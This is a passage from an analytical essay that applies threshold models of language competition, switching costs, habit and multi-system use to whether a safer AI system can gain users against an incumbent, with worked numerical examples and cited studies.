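The second H is centred on the incumbent's threshold, y*. Tamm and colleagues had no data on how thresholds vary, so they call the exact shape a matter of choice. In their worked examples, w is 0.07. With an average threshold of 20%, this means half of all people have thresholds between 16% and 24%, and nine in ten have thresholds between 10% and 30%.

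### How a small rival can escape

In one of the paper's examples, both average thresholds are 0.2, and the language with a relative pull of 0.7 can stand for the safer rival. If everyone has the same thresholds, a rival that starts at 12.5% dies out. If thresholds vary between people (w = 0.07), that rival survives and coexists with the incumbent, but one that starts at 6.25% still dies out.

To see why, suppose a market has 1,600 users. Each month, at most 7% of the incumbent's users switch to the rival and at most 3% of the rival's users switch back (both rates are invented). When the rival has 200 users, about 10% of people have thresholds low enough to join it. That includes 143 of the incumbent's 1,400 users, and 7% of those, or ten, switch each month, while the rival loses six. When the rival has 100 users, only 1.6% of people are willing to join, so it gains fewer than two users a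 month and loses three. The rival shrinks if it starts below about 9.6% of the market. If it starts above that share, but not so high that it takes over, it settles at about 72%.

The same calculation for other values gives the starting share that a rival needs when the average threshold is 20%.

| Relative pull of the rival (γ) | Sharp threshold | w = 0.07 | w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 12% | 6.6% |
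| 0.7 | 20% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6.5% | Any share |
| 0.9 | 20% | 1.2% | Any share |

Pull affects whether a small rival survives in the two right-hand columns, but not in the sharp one. A rival with 5% of users grows if its pull is above 0.84 when w = 0.07, or above 0.64 when w = 0.10. The original model with an exponent of 1.31 requires a pull above 0.71, so a spread of thresholds can leave a small rival better off than having no threshold.

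"Any share" in the table means that the rival can grow from almost nothing. When x is tiny, H(x) is roughly H′(0)x, where H′(0) is the slope of the curve at zero, and nearly everyone else uses the incumbent. The equation then reduces to

dx/dt ≈ [γH′(0) − (1 − γ)]x

and the rival grows if γH′(0) is greater than 1 − γ. For an average threshold of 0.2 and w = 0.07, the slope is about 0.094, so γ must be above 0.91. The rival would need nearly eleven times the incumbent's pull. That is a lot to ask, but with a sharp threshold, or in the original model with an exponent above 1, no pull is enough, because the slope at zero is zero.

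The required pull is very sensitive to the width. It is 0.99 at w = 0.05 and 0.74 at w = 0.10, a width that Tamm and colleagues also use in an illustration. Widening the curve from 0.07 to 0.10 doesn't change the average threshold, but it raises the proportion of people with thresholds below 1% from about one in 900 to one in 250. A survey of a few hundred users about when they would switch could measure the average well and still miss the people with very low thresholds, who decide whether a new rival can start.

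How the formula treats people with no threshold also matters. The bell curve would put about 0.3% of people at zero or below, and the formula removes them. This makes sense for languages, since nobody can pick up one that has no speakers, but a person can try an AI system that has no other users. If those 0.3% stay in the calculation, the pull that a rival needs to grow from nothing falls from 0.91 to 0.80.

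### Granovetter's crowds

A few people with the lowest thresholds can decide the outcome, an idea that predates the models of language competition. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the proportion of a group who must act before that person does, which he took to be the point where the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, which brings in the third, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins in.

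If F(r) is the fraction of people with thresholds at or below r, a riot that has reached r grows as long as F(r) is greater than r. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2. He listed the spread of innovations as a possible application and warned against inferring what people want from what a group ends up doing. A safer system may fail because it lacks a few early users, even if most people would have liked to use it.

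The escape described above is weaker if each person's threshold is fixed, as in Granovetter's model. The easily persuaded then leave first, and the incumbent's remaining users are harder to win over. Tamm and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because it applies H(x) to whoever is using the incumbent at that moment, as if thresholds were constantly redrawn.

If a rival has 1% of users and w = 0.07, only about 0.1% of people have thresholds low enough to join it. Even if they all joined and never left, they would not make up for the other users returning to the incumbent. More generally, people whose thresholds are met move in both directions until a fraction γ of them use the rival, which gives it a share of γH(x). Growth from almost nothing therefore requires γH′(0) to be above 1. With a slope of 0.094, or even the 0.36 that goes with w = 0.10, no pull is strong enough, because γ cannot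 exceed 1. The rival at 12.5% would also shrink if its users are the people with the lowest thresholds, as early adopters probably would be. Only 10% of people have thresholds of 12.5% or less, and 70% of them is 7% of the population.

So quality counts again only if people's willingness to switch varies over time, or if the distribution has a much thicker lower tail than in the example. Some variation over time seems likely, since a user may ignore a new system for months and then try it on a slow afternoon. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated this by giving each person a small chance of acting before their threshold was reached or failing to act afterward. They used the average threshold of 25 and standard deviation of 12.2 from Granovetter's study. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of groups of 100 reached near-universal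 participation. With a little randomness, participation reached everyone within 25 rounds. In groups of ten, the outcome stayed hard to predict even after 100 rounds.

The simulated people decide again in every round and can switch freely. This fits someone trying a chatbot better than a company rebuilding its software. The result for small groups also matters for safety standards, because if only ten developers have to choose, there are few chances for one of them to move early by accident.

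### The frozen state becomes a slow drift

A spread of thresholds also removes the frozen state. When both thresholds are exactly 0.7, a rival with 40% of users keeps them forever. With w = 0.07, about 5% of the rival's users have thresholds low enough to switch to an incumbent with 60%, but only about 0.02% of the incumbent's users would switch to a rival with 40%. The rival therefore shrinks, even with a pull of 0.7. Its share takes about six time units to fall from 40% to 30%. By then half of its remaining users are willing to leave, and the decline speeds up.

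Tamm and colleagues report the same behaviour in their simulations, where the shares slowly converge on one option or the other. Pull has little effect on which option wins. A rival with a pull of 0.7 needs a share above about 48% to win, and one with a pull of 0.9 still needs about 46%, so whichever side has a clear majority wins. Shares change most slowly near this dividing line. A rival with half the market and a pull of 0.7 would eventually win, but would need nearly forty time units to get from 50% to 60%.

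High thresholds therefore protect the rival only temporarily. At the invented rates, where one time unit is ten months, a rival at 40% would lose less than one percentage point in the first year and ten points in about five years. Someone who watched the market for only a year could easily mistake it for stable.

### How well the model fits languages

Tamm and colleagues compared the sharp version of the model with data on six minority languages, three of which were clearly declining. The table gives the mean squared error of each fit (the average squared gap between the fitted and recorded shares) in units of 10^-4, so lower is better. The last column gives the error for a plain exponential decline, in which a language loses the same percentage of its speakers every year.

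| Data | Threshold model | Original model, a at least 1 | Exponential decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh in Wales, 1891–2021 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| Swedish in Finland, 1950–2020 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.08 |
| Swedish in Finland, 1880–2020 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| Quechua in Peru, by age group | 0.106 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

For Welsh, an error of 2.7 means a typical miss of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the original model. The original model fits worse because, when a is at least 1, a shrinking language attracts speakers less and less effectively and so loses a larger percentage of its speakers each year, whereas the recorded decline of Welsh has slowed. In the threshold model, the decline slows as Welsh approaches coexistence at 13% of the population, its fitted relative pull.

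This is good evidence against the original model with the exponent a above 1, but much weaker evidence for a threshold, because the original model fits Welsh just as well when a is 0.086, with an error of 2.68. Tamm and colleagues object that this value is far outside the usual range, and Seoane and Mira likewise describe the earlier fits as consistently above 1. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021) treats the need for an exponent below 1 as a weakness of the original model. But the earlier fits to individual languages already ranged from 0.92 to 1.98, so the usual range doesn't constrain a much.

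In both successful fits, the rate at which people switch to a language hardly responds to its share, as the Welsh figures require. With an exponent of 0.086, halving the share lowers the rate by only 6%, and in the threshold model the rate above the threshold does not depend on the share at all. A threshold of zero would also give such a rate, and coexistence at 13% only requires the Welsh threshold to be below 13%. The fit thus supports the flat part of the curve, which lets a small option survive, but leaves open whether there is a threshold that would lock it out.

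The threshold model fits Swedish since 1950 better than any other case, with errors about a sixteenth of the original model's. The fit implies coexistence at 5% and so a threshold below 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the thresholds of 29% to 88% that follow from the learning times in the earlier simulation study, unless Finnish speakers meet Swedish speakers far more often than they would under random mixing. The result also depends on the starting date. When fitted to the whole series from 1880, the threshold model does no better than a plain exponential decline, and it predicts that Swedish will go extinct. Tamm and colleagues separated the post-war years after seeing that the curve changed shape around the Second World War. The split is reasonable because wars and independence could well have changed the parameters, but choosing the period that way makes a good fit less surprising.

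Migration is a simpler explanation for the Swedish figures. Folktinget (2023), an assembly that represents Finland's Swedish speakers, reports that their number rose from just under 295,000 in 1880 to about 350,000 by the mid-1900s, while their share of the population fell from 14% to about 8.5% because the rest of the population grew faster. Their number then dropped as people emigrated to Sweden. Folktinget attributes the recent levelling off to the end of that emigration and to mixed families, who now register about two thirds of their children as Swedish-speaking. None of these changes requires a threshold, and much of the change doesn't involve adults switching languages.

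Immigration also lowers the Swedish share of Finland's population, even when no Swedish speaker switches language. According to Statistics Finland's *Population structure 2024*, 10.8% of the population had a foreign native language at the end of that year. Tamm and colleagues avoided this problem for Canada by counting only English and French speakers, but they describe no such correction for Finland. Growth in the number of AI users could mislead in the same way, because a rival's share can fall even if it keeps all its users.

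### The one measured threshold

Quechua is the only case in which the fit gives a value for the threshold, 14.7%. According to the model, some Spanish speakers took up Quechua until its share of speakers fell below that level, and then none did. The fitted yearly loss then tripled, from about 0.13 to 0.38 percentage points. The model predicts the same sudden worsening for a safer system that isn't attractive enough.

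Yet the original model fits almost as well without any sudden change. With an exponent of 1.4, the rate at which Spanish speakers switch to Quechua falls gradually, from one in 120 a year around 1950 to one in 870 around 2020. A curve made of two exponential declines, joined where Quechua's share is 12.1%, has less than a quarter of the error of either model, but Tamm and colleagues say they know of no mechanism that would produce it. The data also come from a single census that recorded the first language people learned in childhood, so age groups stand in for earlier years. Something seems to have changed when Quechua was at 12% to 15%, but a threshold is only one possible explanation.

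The shares of the other three languages have barely changed. At its average pace, the share of French in Canada would take 370 years to change by a factor of about 2.7. The same change would take 560 years for English in Quebec and 700 for Russian in Estonia, compared with 50 to 130 years for the declining languages. Tamm and colleagues suggest that these three populations are frozen or nearly so, because most people have too little contact with the other group to make learning its language worthwhile. They add that migration and different birth and death rates might explain even the small changes.

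The data series are short, with the Canadian figures beginning in 1991 and the Estonian estimate based on three censuses. The data also record a person's main or home language, so someone who learns French for work but speaks English at home is not counted as having switched. The original model can also produce constant shares if a = 1 and the two languages have equal pull. When shares stay constant, fitting the model cannot determine the pull or the time unit. Except in a two-stage decline like that of Quechua, the data give at best a range for each threshold.

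### How long a time unit would be for AI

The fitted time unit is 55 years for Welsh, 27.5 for Swedish since 1950 and 34.5 for Quechua, roughly in line with the 50 years assumed for languages in general. These values can't be used for AI, where the unit has to come from how often people would switch if everyone around them used the other option.

Suppose that individual users would take three months on average to switch in either direction. The two highest switching rates are then one third per month each, and the time unit is six weeks. The unit is one year for companies that would take two years because they seldom review suppliers, and two years for developers that would take four years to change their safety procedures. A rival below its threshold, with the same pull as the incumbent, would lose half its users in about two months among individuals, 17 months among companies and nearly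 three years among developers. A safety standard could therefore be certain to fail and still look healthy for years after a consumer product in the same position had disappeared.

A short time unit also makes the threshold formula less reliable, because the formula holds only while shares change slowly compared with how long people remember. The two-year memory in the earlier simulation study is short compared with a 50-year unit, but a user who remembers the past month of colleagues' recommendations has a memory nearly as long as the six-week unit.

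The equation also holds relative pull constant. Tamm and colleagues doubted that it stayed constant over 140 years of Finnish history, about five of their fitted time units. For companies choosing AI systems, five units would be five years. Developers release new models several times a year, and a single release can make either system more attractive, so a rival's pull could change more than once in the eight months it would need to get halfway to the predicted balance.

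## Do switching costs and habit create a threshold?

The thresholds discussed so far come from how people learn languages. AI users have more ordinary reasons to stay with a system, such as saved conversations, instructions written for one model, or habit. Any of these can stop a user from switching, but they create a threshold only if switching becomes more worthwhile as others switch. The work of moving to a safer system is the same however many others have moved, so it does not create a threshold by itself.

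### From costs to thresholds

Tamm and colleagues do not derive their thresholds from costs. The calculation that follows does, and neither its formulas nor its numbers are theirs.

Suppose that each user of an option gains v times its share from the other people who use it. At a share x, this network benefit is vx for the rival and v(1 − x) for the incumbent, a difference of v(2x − 1). Let Δq be the rival's lead in quality as users see it, and c the switching cost, with one-off costs spread over the time a user expects to keep the new system. A user of the incumbent then moves if

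Δq + v(2x − 1) > c

A user of the rival makes the same comparison in reverse, and goes back if v(2y − 1) − Δq is greater than c. Solving for the two shares gives

x* = 1/2 + (c − Δq)/(2v)

y* = 1/2 + (c + Δq)/(2v)

Suppose v = 1, c = 0.3 and Δq = 0.2, with one unit worth $100 a year. When the rival has 40% of users, its network is worth $40 to each of them and the incumbent's is worth $60. The rival's $20 lead in quality cancels the difference, so nobody pays the $30 switching cost in either direction. At 60%, the rival is worth $40 more than the incumbent, so the incumbent's users switch. At 20%, it is worth $40 less, so its own users leave. The incumbent's users switch when the rival's share exceeds x* = 55%, and the rival's users switch when the incumbent's share exceeds y* = 75%. Shares therefore stay fixed when the rival has between 25% and 55%, and a rival with 5% loses all its users.

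The two thresholds add up to 1 + c/v. Without a switching cost they add up to 1, and there is a single tipping point, at 40% in this example, much like the critical share in the original model. The network effect creates that tipping point, and the switching cost only widens it into a frozen range of width c/v, where nobody switches.

| Network effect (v) | Switching cost (c) | Rival's lead (Δq) | Outcome |
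|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $20 | The rival wins above 40% and dies out below |
| $100 | $30 | $20 | Frozen from 25% to 55% |
| $100 | $80 | $20 | Frozen at any share up to 80% |
| $100 | $30 | $140 | The rival wins from any start |
| $0 | $30 | $20 | Nobody moves at any share |
| $0 | $30 | $40 | Everyone moves at any share |

The incumbent's users respond to the rival's share only when its lead in quality is between c − v and c + v. Below that range they stay even if everyone else has left, and above it they switch even if nobody else has. With a network effect (v) of $100 and a switching cost (c) of $30, the range is −$70 to $130, which covers most plausible rivals. If the network effect is only $10, the range is $20 to $40. So a weaker network effect makes it less likely that adoption depends on a threshold.

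High switching costs also protect a small rival, as the third row shows. At a cost of $80, a rival with 5% of users keeps them all, because going back would also cost $80. But going back may cost less than leaving did, since people who leave an AI system often keep their old account and its history and could return for almost nothing. If moving to the rival costs $30 and going back costs nothing, the frozen range shrinks to between 40% and 55%. A rival with 30% of users then loses them, though it would have kept them if going back also cost $30. Users become harder for the incumbent to win back only as they build up a history with the rival.

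New users have no history with either system, so for them the tipping point is 40%. In a growing market, their choices end the frozen state. A rival with a 45% share attracts every newcomer, so its share grows, and once it passes 55% the incumbent's existing users switch too. A rival with 35% attracts no newcomers, so its share shrinks, and at 25% its own users start to leave.

A switching cost can't be negative, so the two thresholds never add up to less than 1, and coexistence is impossible if users are all alike. Costs and benefits therefore have trouble explaining the language data, because the model's best fits, to Welsh and to Swedish since 1950, are cases of coexistence. They better explain the nearly frozen languages of Canada and Estonia. Tamm and colleagues' account of learning through meetings can produce lower thresholds, because a learner needs only enough contact with the new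 language, regardless of contact with the old one, while a user weighing two networks has to compare them.

Differences between users can restore coexistence. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 adults in the United States who use AI assistants. Anthropic's Claude was the main assistant for 7% of them but the main choice for 33% of coding tasks. A system whose lead in one kind of work is larger than c + v can win that work starting with no users and still be unable to spread to the rest of the market.

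Differences in switching costs can limit a rival's share even without a network effect. If costs are spread evenly across users between $0 and $100 and the rival's lead is worth $20, a fifth of users will switch, whatever the others do. The rival then stops at 20%, which might look like a frozen state. Improving the rival slightly would distinguish the two cases. Another $10 of quality would bring in another tenth of users here, but would usually change nothing in a frozen market.

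### Which AI costs depend on other people

| What holds users in place | Individual user | Developer building on a model | Does it weaken as the rival spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history and memory | Conversations, preferences, files | Customers' stored sessions | No |
| Prompts tuned to one model | A few saved instructions | Hundreds of instructions and tests | Only if others publish prompts that work |
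| Fine-tuning | Rare | Training and testing again | Mostly no |
| Agent permissions | Granting access to mail and files again | A new security review | Mostly no |
| Agent tools and integrations | Apps that support one assistant | Links to databases and other software | Yes, if outsiders build them |
| Skills | Personal practice | Training and hiring staff | Training no, hiring yes |
| Peers' advice | Friends and colleagues | Engineers at other companies | Yes |

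Most of what keeps an individual user with an incumbent belongs in the rows marked "no". Zou argues that history, preferences and uploaded files make leaving harder as they build up. A participant in the interview study *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Google's Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about the participant's passion for birds. Teaching Claude the same things might take a whole day, which the participant found "just too annoying". In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, a conceptual paper with no data, Dorri and Zwick (2025) add that people cannot reconstruct the full history of such a relationship without the system's help. This switching cost grows with the time a person has spent with the incumbent and is no smaller when the rival has half the market.

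There is less evidence on skill. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied 246 people who had gained experience with GPT-3.5 before they tried GPT-4. It describes the opposing effects of the knowledge people bring from the old model and their urge to explore the new one. But both models came from OpenAI, so the comparison can't show how hard it is to switch providers.

The size of these costs is unclear. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chat-assistant users, found that only 17.6% used a single platform and took this as a sign of low switching costs. That doesn't quite follow, since someone can try a second assistant without giving up anything stored in the first. Changes of main assistant are better evidence. Eight respondents had switched to Mistral, although only 30 of the 237 (about 13%) used it at all. If there were a sharp adoption threshold of 20%, nobody would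 have switched to it.

Developers have more to lose from switching, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model has to learn where the model fails, write instructions that suit it and test the result. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this turns into lock-in. In the paper's economic model, an incumbent sells a company access to its AI model, which the company adapts for its own customers. As customers use the product, the company learns to adapt the AI model more cheaply. A competitor appears in the next period, and the company loses some of that advantage if it switches.

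Only one company buys access in this model, so its lock-in cannot depend on how many other companies have switched. The lock-in comes from the company's own experience, and it weakens if that experience also helps with the competitor's model. In the terms used above, c is large and v is zero. A safer model with no other customers could win such a company if its advantage outweighed the lost experience.

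The incumbent can also influence the switching cost. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, it chooses its fee and how much technical information and tooling to publish. Published material makes the incumbent's model easier to use, but some of it also helps customers use a competitor's. When learning is weak, the incumbent charges a high fee, publishes everything and lets the customer leave later. When learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make leaving harder. When learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee so that the customer uses the model more and builds up experience that makes switching harder. These results are theoretical, and the paper does not estimate how strong the learning is in practice.

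Some costs for developers fall as a system spreads. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A developer who needs a version of Qwen for a particular job may find one already made, while a new rival has nothing comparable. It also becomes easier to hire people who know the system, as it did for offices that needed typists. But shared work can help the rival too, because test procedures and data tools written for one model often work with another.

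Popularity can make a system less useful. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists switching costs, bundled products, trust and the capacity to serve customers among the things that protect established AI companies. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its capacity to serve customers, and the company paused new subscriptions. A rival short of computing capacity is most attractive while it has few users, whereas an adoption threshold would put it at a disadvantage at that stage.

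### Does learning work as it does for languages?

People can learn an AI system by using it, without meeting its other users, so the main reason Tamm and colleagues give for a threshold does not apply to individuals. It mostly does not apply to developers either, because they gain the experience that Xu and colleagues describe by running their own products.

People may still need other users to bring a system to their attention. The programmer in the earlier example talked with two colleagues a day and wanted 12 favourable conversations in 30 days, which gave a threshold of 20%. Suppose the programmer also reads 48 posts a day by other programmers, chosen at random, and gives each the same weight as a conversation. That makes 1,500 contacts in 30 days, and the threshold drops to 0.8%. Few people would trust a stranger's post as much as a colleague's advice, so the true figure would be higher.

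Zou's survey suggests that an assistant can become known to many people even if few use it as their main one. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of respondents, but 79% had heard of it and 34% had used it in the past month. Perplexity was the main assistant for 0.5%, and 47% had heard of it.

Small systems have more trouble gaining trust. Of the people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% placed it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figure among non-users was 54%, and the gap with users was smaller. Zou concludes that challengers have to earn trust through use, but notes that the survey does not show whether using Claude raises trust or whether people who already trust it are more likely to use it. If non-users do underrate a system, the quality lead in the formula, Δq, is too low for them. A trial could correct this, but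 it may not reveal that the system is safer.

Developers try models that hardly anyone uses yet. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many models, and found that new models gain users rapidly and then level off within weeks. Under a strict threshold, a model with no users would never gain any. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, since choice is much of the reason to use a marketplace, so the result is weak evidence about companies with large custom systems.

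Peers' advice may matter most for such companies. An engineer can test a model's answers in an afternoon, but it takes longer to find out whether the model stays reliable under heavy use or whether its maker handles failures well. Similar companies can report on both, and a cautious company might wait for several reports. This wait is a threshold, but it depends on the number of reports rather than the share of the industry they come from.

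### Habit and a test with search engines

Habit has no natural connection with share either. Its simplest effect is that people rarely reconsider their choice. In the invented example used before, at most 6% of the incumbent's users switch each month and at most 4% of the rival's users switch back. If habit makes everybody reconsider half as often, these rates fall to 3% and 2%. The relative pull is still 0.6, and everything takes twice as long.

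Habit hurts the rival more if it affects only the incumbent's users, who have had longer to form it. The rates are then 3% and 4%, and the rival's relative pull falls to 0.43. In the original model with an exponent of 1.31, this raises the share the rival needs from 21% to 72%. In the model with thresholds of 20%, the rival still needs 20%, but it settles at 43% of the market instead of 60%.

The most informative measurements come from search engines. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited US desktop users in 2024 and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They analyzed data from the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. Before the experiment, 96% of participants did most of their searches on Google. The researchers randomly assigned Google users to several groups.

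One group had to choose a default search engine and received instructions for setting it. Only 1.2% switched to Microsoft's Bing. Another group received offers of money to use Bing for two weeks, and then everyone in it had to make the same choice without pay. An offer of $10 persuaded 58% to switch, and 33% of those who switched kept Bing afterward, or about 19% of everyone offered $10.

Bing was no more popular in the wider market two weeks later, but the participants now had experience of using it. The 1.2% alone might have made us suspect a threshold, since hardly anyone chose an option that hardly anyone used. After the two weeks, participants rated Bing's quality higher than before, and in an exit survey 66% of those who had deliberately kept it said it was better than they had expected. In the same survey, 57% said they had got used to it, so habit had begun to favor the rival within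 two weeks.

The response to money was also gradual. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, and an offer of $25 raised it to 74%. Many people were close to indifferent and others strongly preferred Google, as we would expect if personal tastes determine which search engine people choose.

A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for just two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to change back afterward. Among those who accepted, Bing's share was 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When asked why they stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or were too lazy. This second answer is close to habit in the strict sense, because changing back takes only a few clicks.

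Allcott and colleagues fitted the rule derived above with v = 0, in which a person switches if the other engine's perceived lead in quality, plus the person's own taste, exceeds a switching cost. They estimate that switching costs are negligible but that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice. Without switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs about quality, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, so most of its share reflects what people prefer.

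The model leaves out network effects among users, so it could not have found a threshold. The researchers did examine whether market share might matter through data, since a larger search engine collects more of it and can use it to improve its results. They estimate that with Google's data, Bing's click-through rate, a common measure of relevance, would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of the analysis speculative. If it is right, an incumbent can hold about 90% of a market for years even when its share does very little to reinforce itself.

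Switching costs are probably higher for AI assistants than for search engines, because an assistant stores more that its users would miss. Habit may be stronger too. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for some participants, a survey-based profile for others, and no personal information for the rest. Repeated use had more effect than personal information on how competent, useful and close to them participants found the chatbot.

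If that attachment affects what people choose, moving their stored data to a rival would remove only part of what keeps them from switching. People might also become attached to the rival after a few days of using it, much as they got used to Bing. The experiment tested neither possibility because it did not offer anyone a different chatbot. Zou asked users directly why they stayed. Claude's users gave habit the lowest rating of any group, but still rated it 3.3 out of 5. Zou does not show how much of people's choice comes from habit and how much from how well each system suits their tasks.

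### People who rarely or never switch

A group that never reconsiders can affect the outcome even though its habit sets no threshold. In the example with a 55% threshold, suppose that 50% of all users never leave the incumbent. Even if everyone else switched, the rival would reach only 50%. The network effect creates the threshold, and habit keeps the rival below it. Without the network effect, the same habit would only limit the rival to half the market.

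*Heterogeneous volatility in language shift models* (Rodríguez Díaz, 2024) gives parts of the population different levels of volatility in the Abrams-Strogatz model, so that some people are more reluctant to switch languages than others. Both languages can then survive. In some cases there are two stable forms of coexistence, and the reluctant group has an important influence on which language prevails.

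*The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits* (2025) adds people who never change, called zealots. When two groups of zealots compete, the population settles into the same stable mixture whatever the starting shares, because neither group can disappear and each keeps influencing everyone else.

Adding such people to the threshold model changes its predictions too. Suppose both thresholds are 20% and 34% of all users never leave the incumbent, using the estimate for search engines. The incumbent's share then never falls below its threshold, so some of the rival's users always go back. A rival that starts at 25% with a relative pull of 0.9 would otherwise take the whole market, but here it stops at 59%, which is 0.9 times the 66% of users who are willing to move. Inattentive users differ from loyal ones, though, because they would probably stay with a safer AI system if someone else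 installed it for them. In the search experiment, the people who forgot to change their default stayed with Bing.

Committed users can help a small rival grow when thresholds vary, but can only keep it alive when the threshold is sharp. In the earlier case, with an average threshold of 20%, a width of 0.07 and a relative pull of 0.7, a rival needed a starting share of 9.6%. If people's thresholds vary from month to month, a group of just under 3% who never leave lets the rival grow until it coexists with the incumbent. The group keeps the rival visible, and the few people willing to join at any moment accumulate faster than they leave. If each person's threshold is fixed, the willing people soon run out, and even a committed group of 5% raises the rival's share to only about 6%.

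## Users who keep both systems

Someone who adopts a safer AI system can keep using the old one. The equations so far don't include people who use both, but the 2025 threshold model by Tamm and colleagues includes bilinguals, who correspond to people with two AI assistants.

The new model has three groups. Applied to AI, x is now the share of people who use only the rival, y the share who use only the incumbent, and z the share who use both. Users can't switch directly from one system to the other. They first add the second system and may later drop the first. An older model by Minett and Wang has the same three groups but no thresholds. One language always dies out in that model, so letting people use both systems is not enough to save a small rival.

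### Adding a system and keeping it

The take-up threshold, T, is the share of people who must use only one option before any users of the other add it. The retention threshold, R, is the support an option needs for people who use both to keep it, since bilinguals eventually lose a language they rarely use.

Tamm and colleagues assume that bilinguals do nothing to help others learn, because they talk to monolinguals in the language both already know. Bilinguals do help one another keep a language up, so each counts as half a monolingual towards retention. If both options have the same thresholds, the equations are

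dx/dt = −(1 − γ)xΘ(y − T) + δzΘ(R − y − z/2)

dy/dt = −γyΘ(x − T) + δzΘ(R − x − z/2)

and z is whatever remains. The relative pull, γ, now governs how fast people add the rival. The new quantity, δ, is the rate at which users of both drop an option that has too little support, divided by the sum of the two highest take-up rates. Tamm and colleagues put it at about a tenth, because people usually learn a language faster than they lose one.

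In the worked example, T is 0.3, R is 0.15 and the two options have equal pull. Suppose there are 1,000 users, and 5% of those willing to add the other system do so each month (an invented rate). If 750 people use only the incumbent and 250 only the rival, the rival's users begin adding the incumbent. The incumbent's users don't add the rival, because its 25% share is below the 30% take-up threshold. After about 32 months, 200 of the rival's 250 users have both systems. The rival's support is then 50 plus half of 200, or 150, which is the 15% retention threshold. From that point, users of both start to drop the rival, and it dies out. The rival's user count stays at 250 for those 32 months, so anyone watching that number has no warning.

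If 600 people start with the incumbent and 400 with the rival, both groups are above the 30% take-up threshold, so each starts adding the other's system. After about six months, 450 people use only the incumbent, 300 only the rival and 250 both. The rival's exclusive users are now down to 30%, so the incumbent's users stop adding the rival, while the rival's exclusive users go on adding the incumbent. In the end, 450 people use only the incumbent, none use only the rival and 550 use both. (A figure caption in the paper swaps the last two numbers, but these follow from the equations.) The rival's support is 275, well above the 150 needed for people to keep it. It has grown from 400 users to 550, all of whom also use the incumbent.

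The first result depends heavily on counting users of both systems at half weight, although Tamm and colleagues do not expect their results to be very sensitive to the weight. At full weight, the rival that started with 250 users would keep a support of 250, and a quarter of the population would go on using it. Full weight seems at least as reasonable for AI, since someone who uses two assistants can share tips about either.

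### Five outcomes, two of them permanent

The model has five possible outcomes when the two options are equal in every respect. When Tamm and colleagues let thresholds vary between people, shares that were frozen begin to drift, as in the two-option model.

| Outcome | What it would mean for AI | When thresholds vary |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone uses only one of the systems | Permanent |
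| Frozen state | All three groups keep their shares, and nobody adds or drops anything | Long transient |
| One system alone, or both | Some people use only the incumbent and the rest use both | Long transient |
| Split | Some use only the incumbent, others only the rival, nobody both | Long transient |
| Coexistence of all three groups | People keep adding and dropping systems at balanced rates | Permanent |

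The transients can be very long. In the example that ended with 55% using both, that mixture lasted from about time 5 to about time 50, when the smaller language died out. At 5% a month in each direction, a time unit is ten months, so the mixture would last from roughly year 4 to year 42, longer than anyone should expect today's AI systems to survive. Even with a unit of six weeks, it would last more than five years. For AI, the distinction between a transient and a permanent outcome may therefore matter little in practice.

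All three groups coexist only if take-up thresholds are low and retention thresholds are above one half, so that people keep adding and dropping systems. If they drop each system as readily as they add it, the model predicts that a third of people will be in each group.

Tamm and colleagues offer some evidence that real societies are close to the mixed and split outcomes. They studied the languages people use on Twitter in 12 places with two dominant languages. In nine, the minority-language speakers are either mostly bilingual, as in Galicia, or mostly monolingual, as in Belgium. This pattern fits those outcomes, but Belgium and Cyprus are divided geographically by language, which would keep people monolingual even without an adoption threshold.

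### When trying a second system costs almost nothing

People can learn an AI system without meeting its other users, so an individual's take-up threshold is probably close to zero. Some people do wait for a signal from others. In the diary study *One Is Not Enough*, four of the ten participants had tried models that people around them had recommended, and one relied on experts' LinkedIn posts. But a few recommendations require far fewer existing users than a threshold of 30% of the population.

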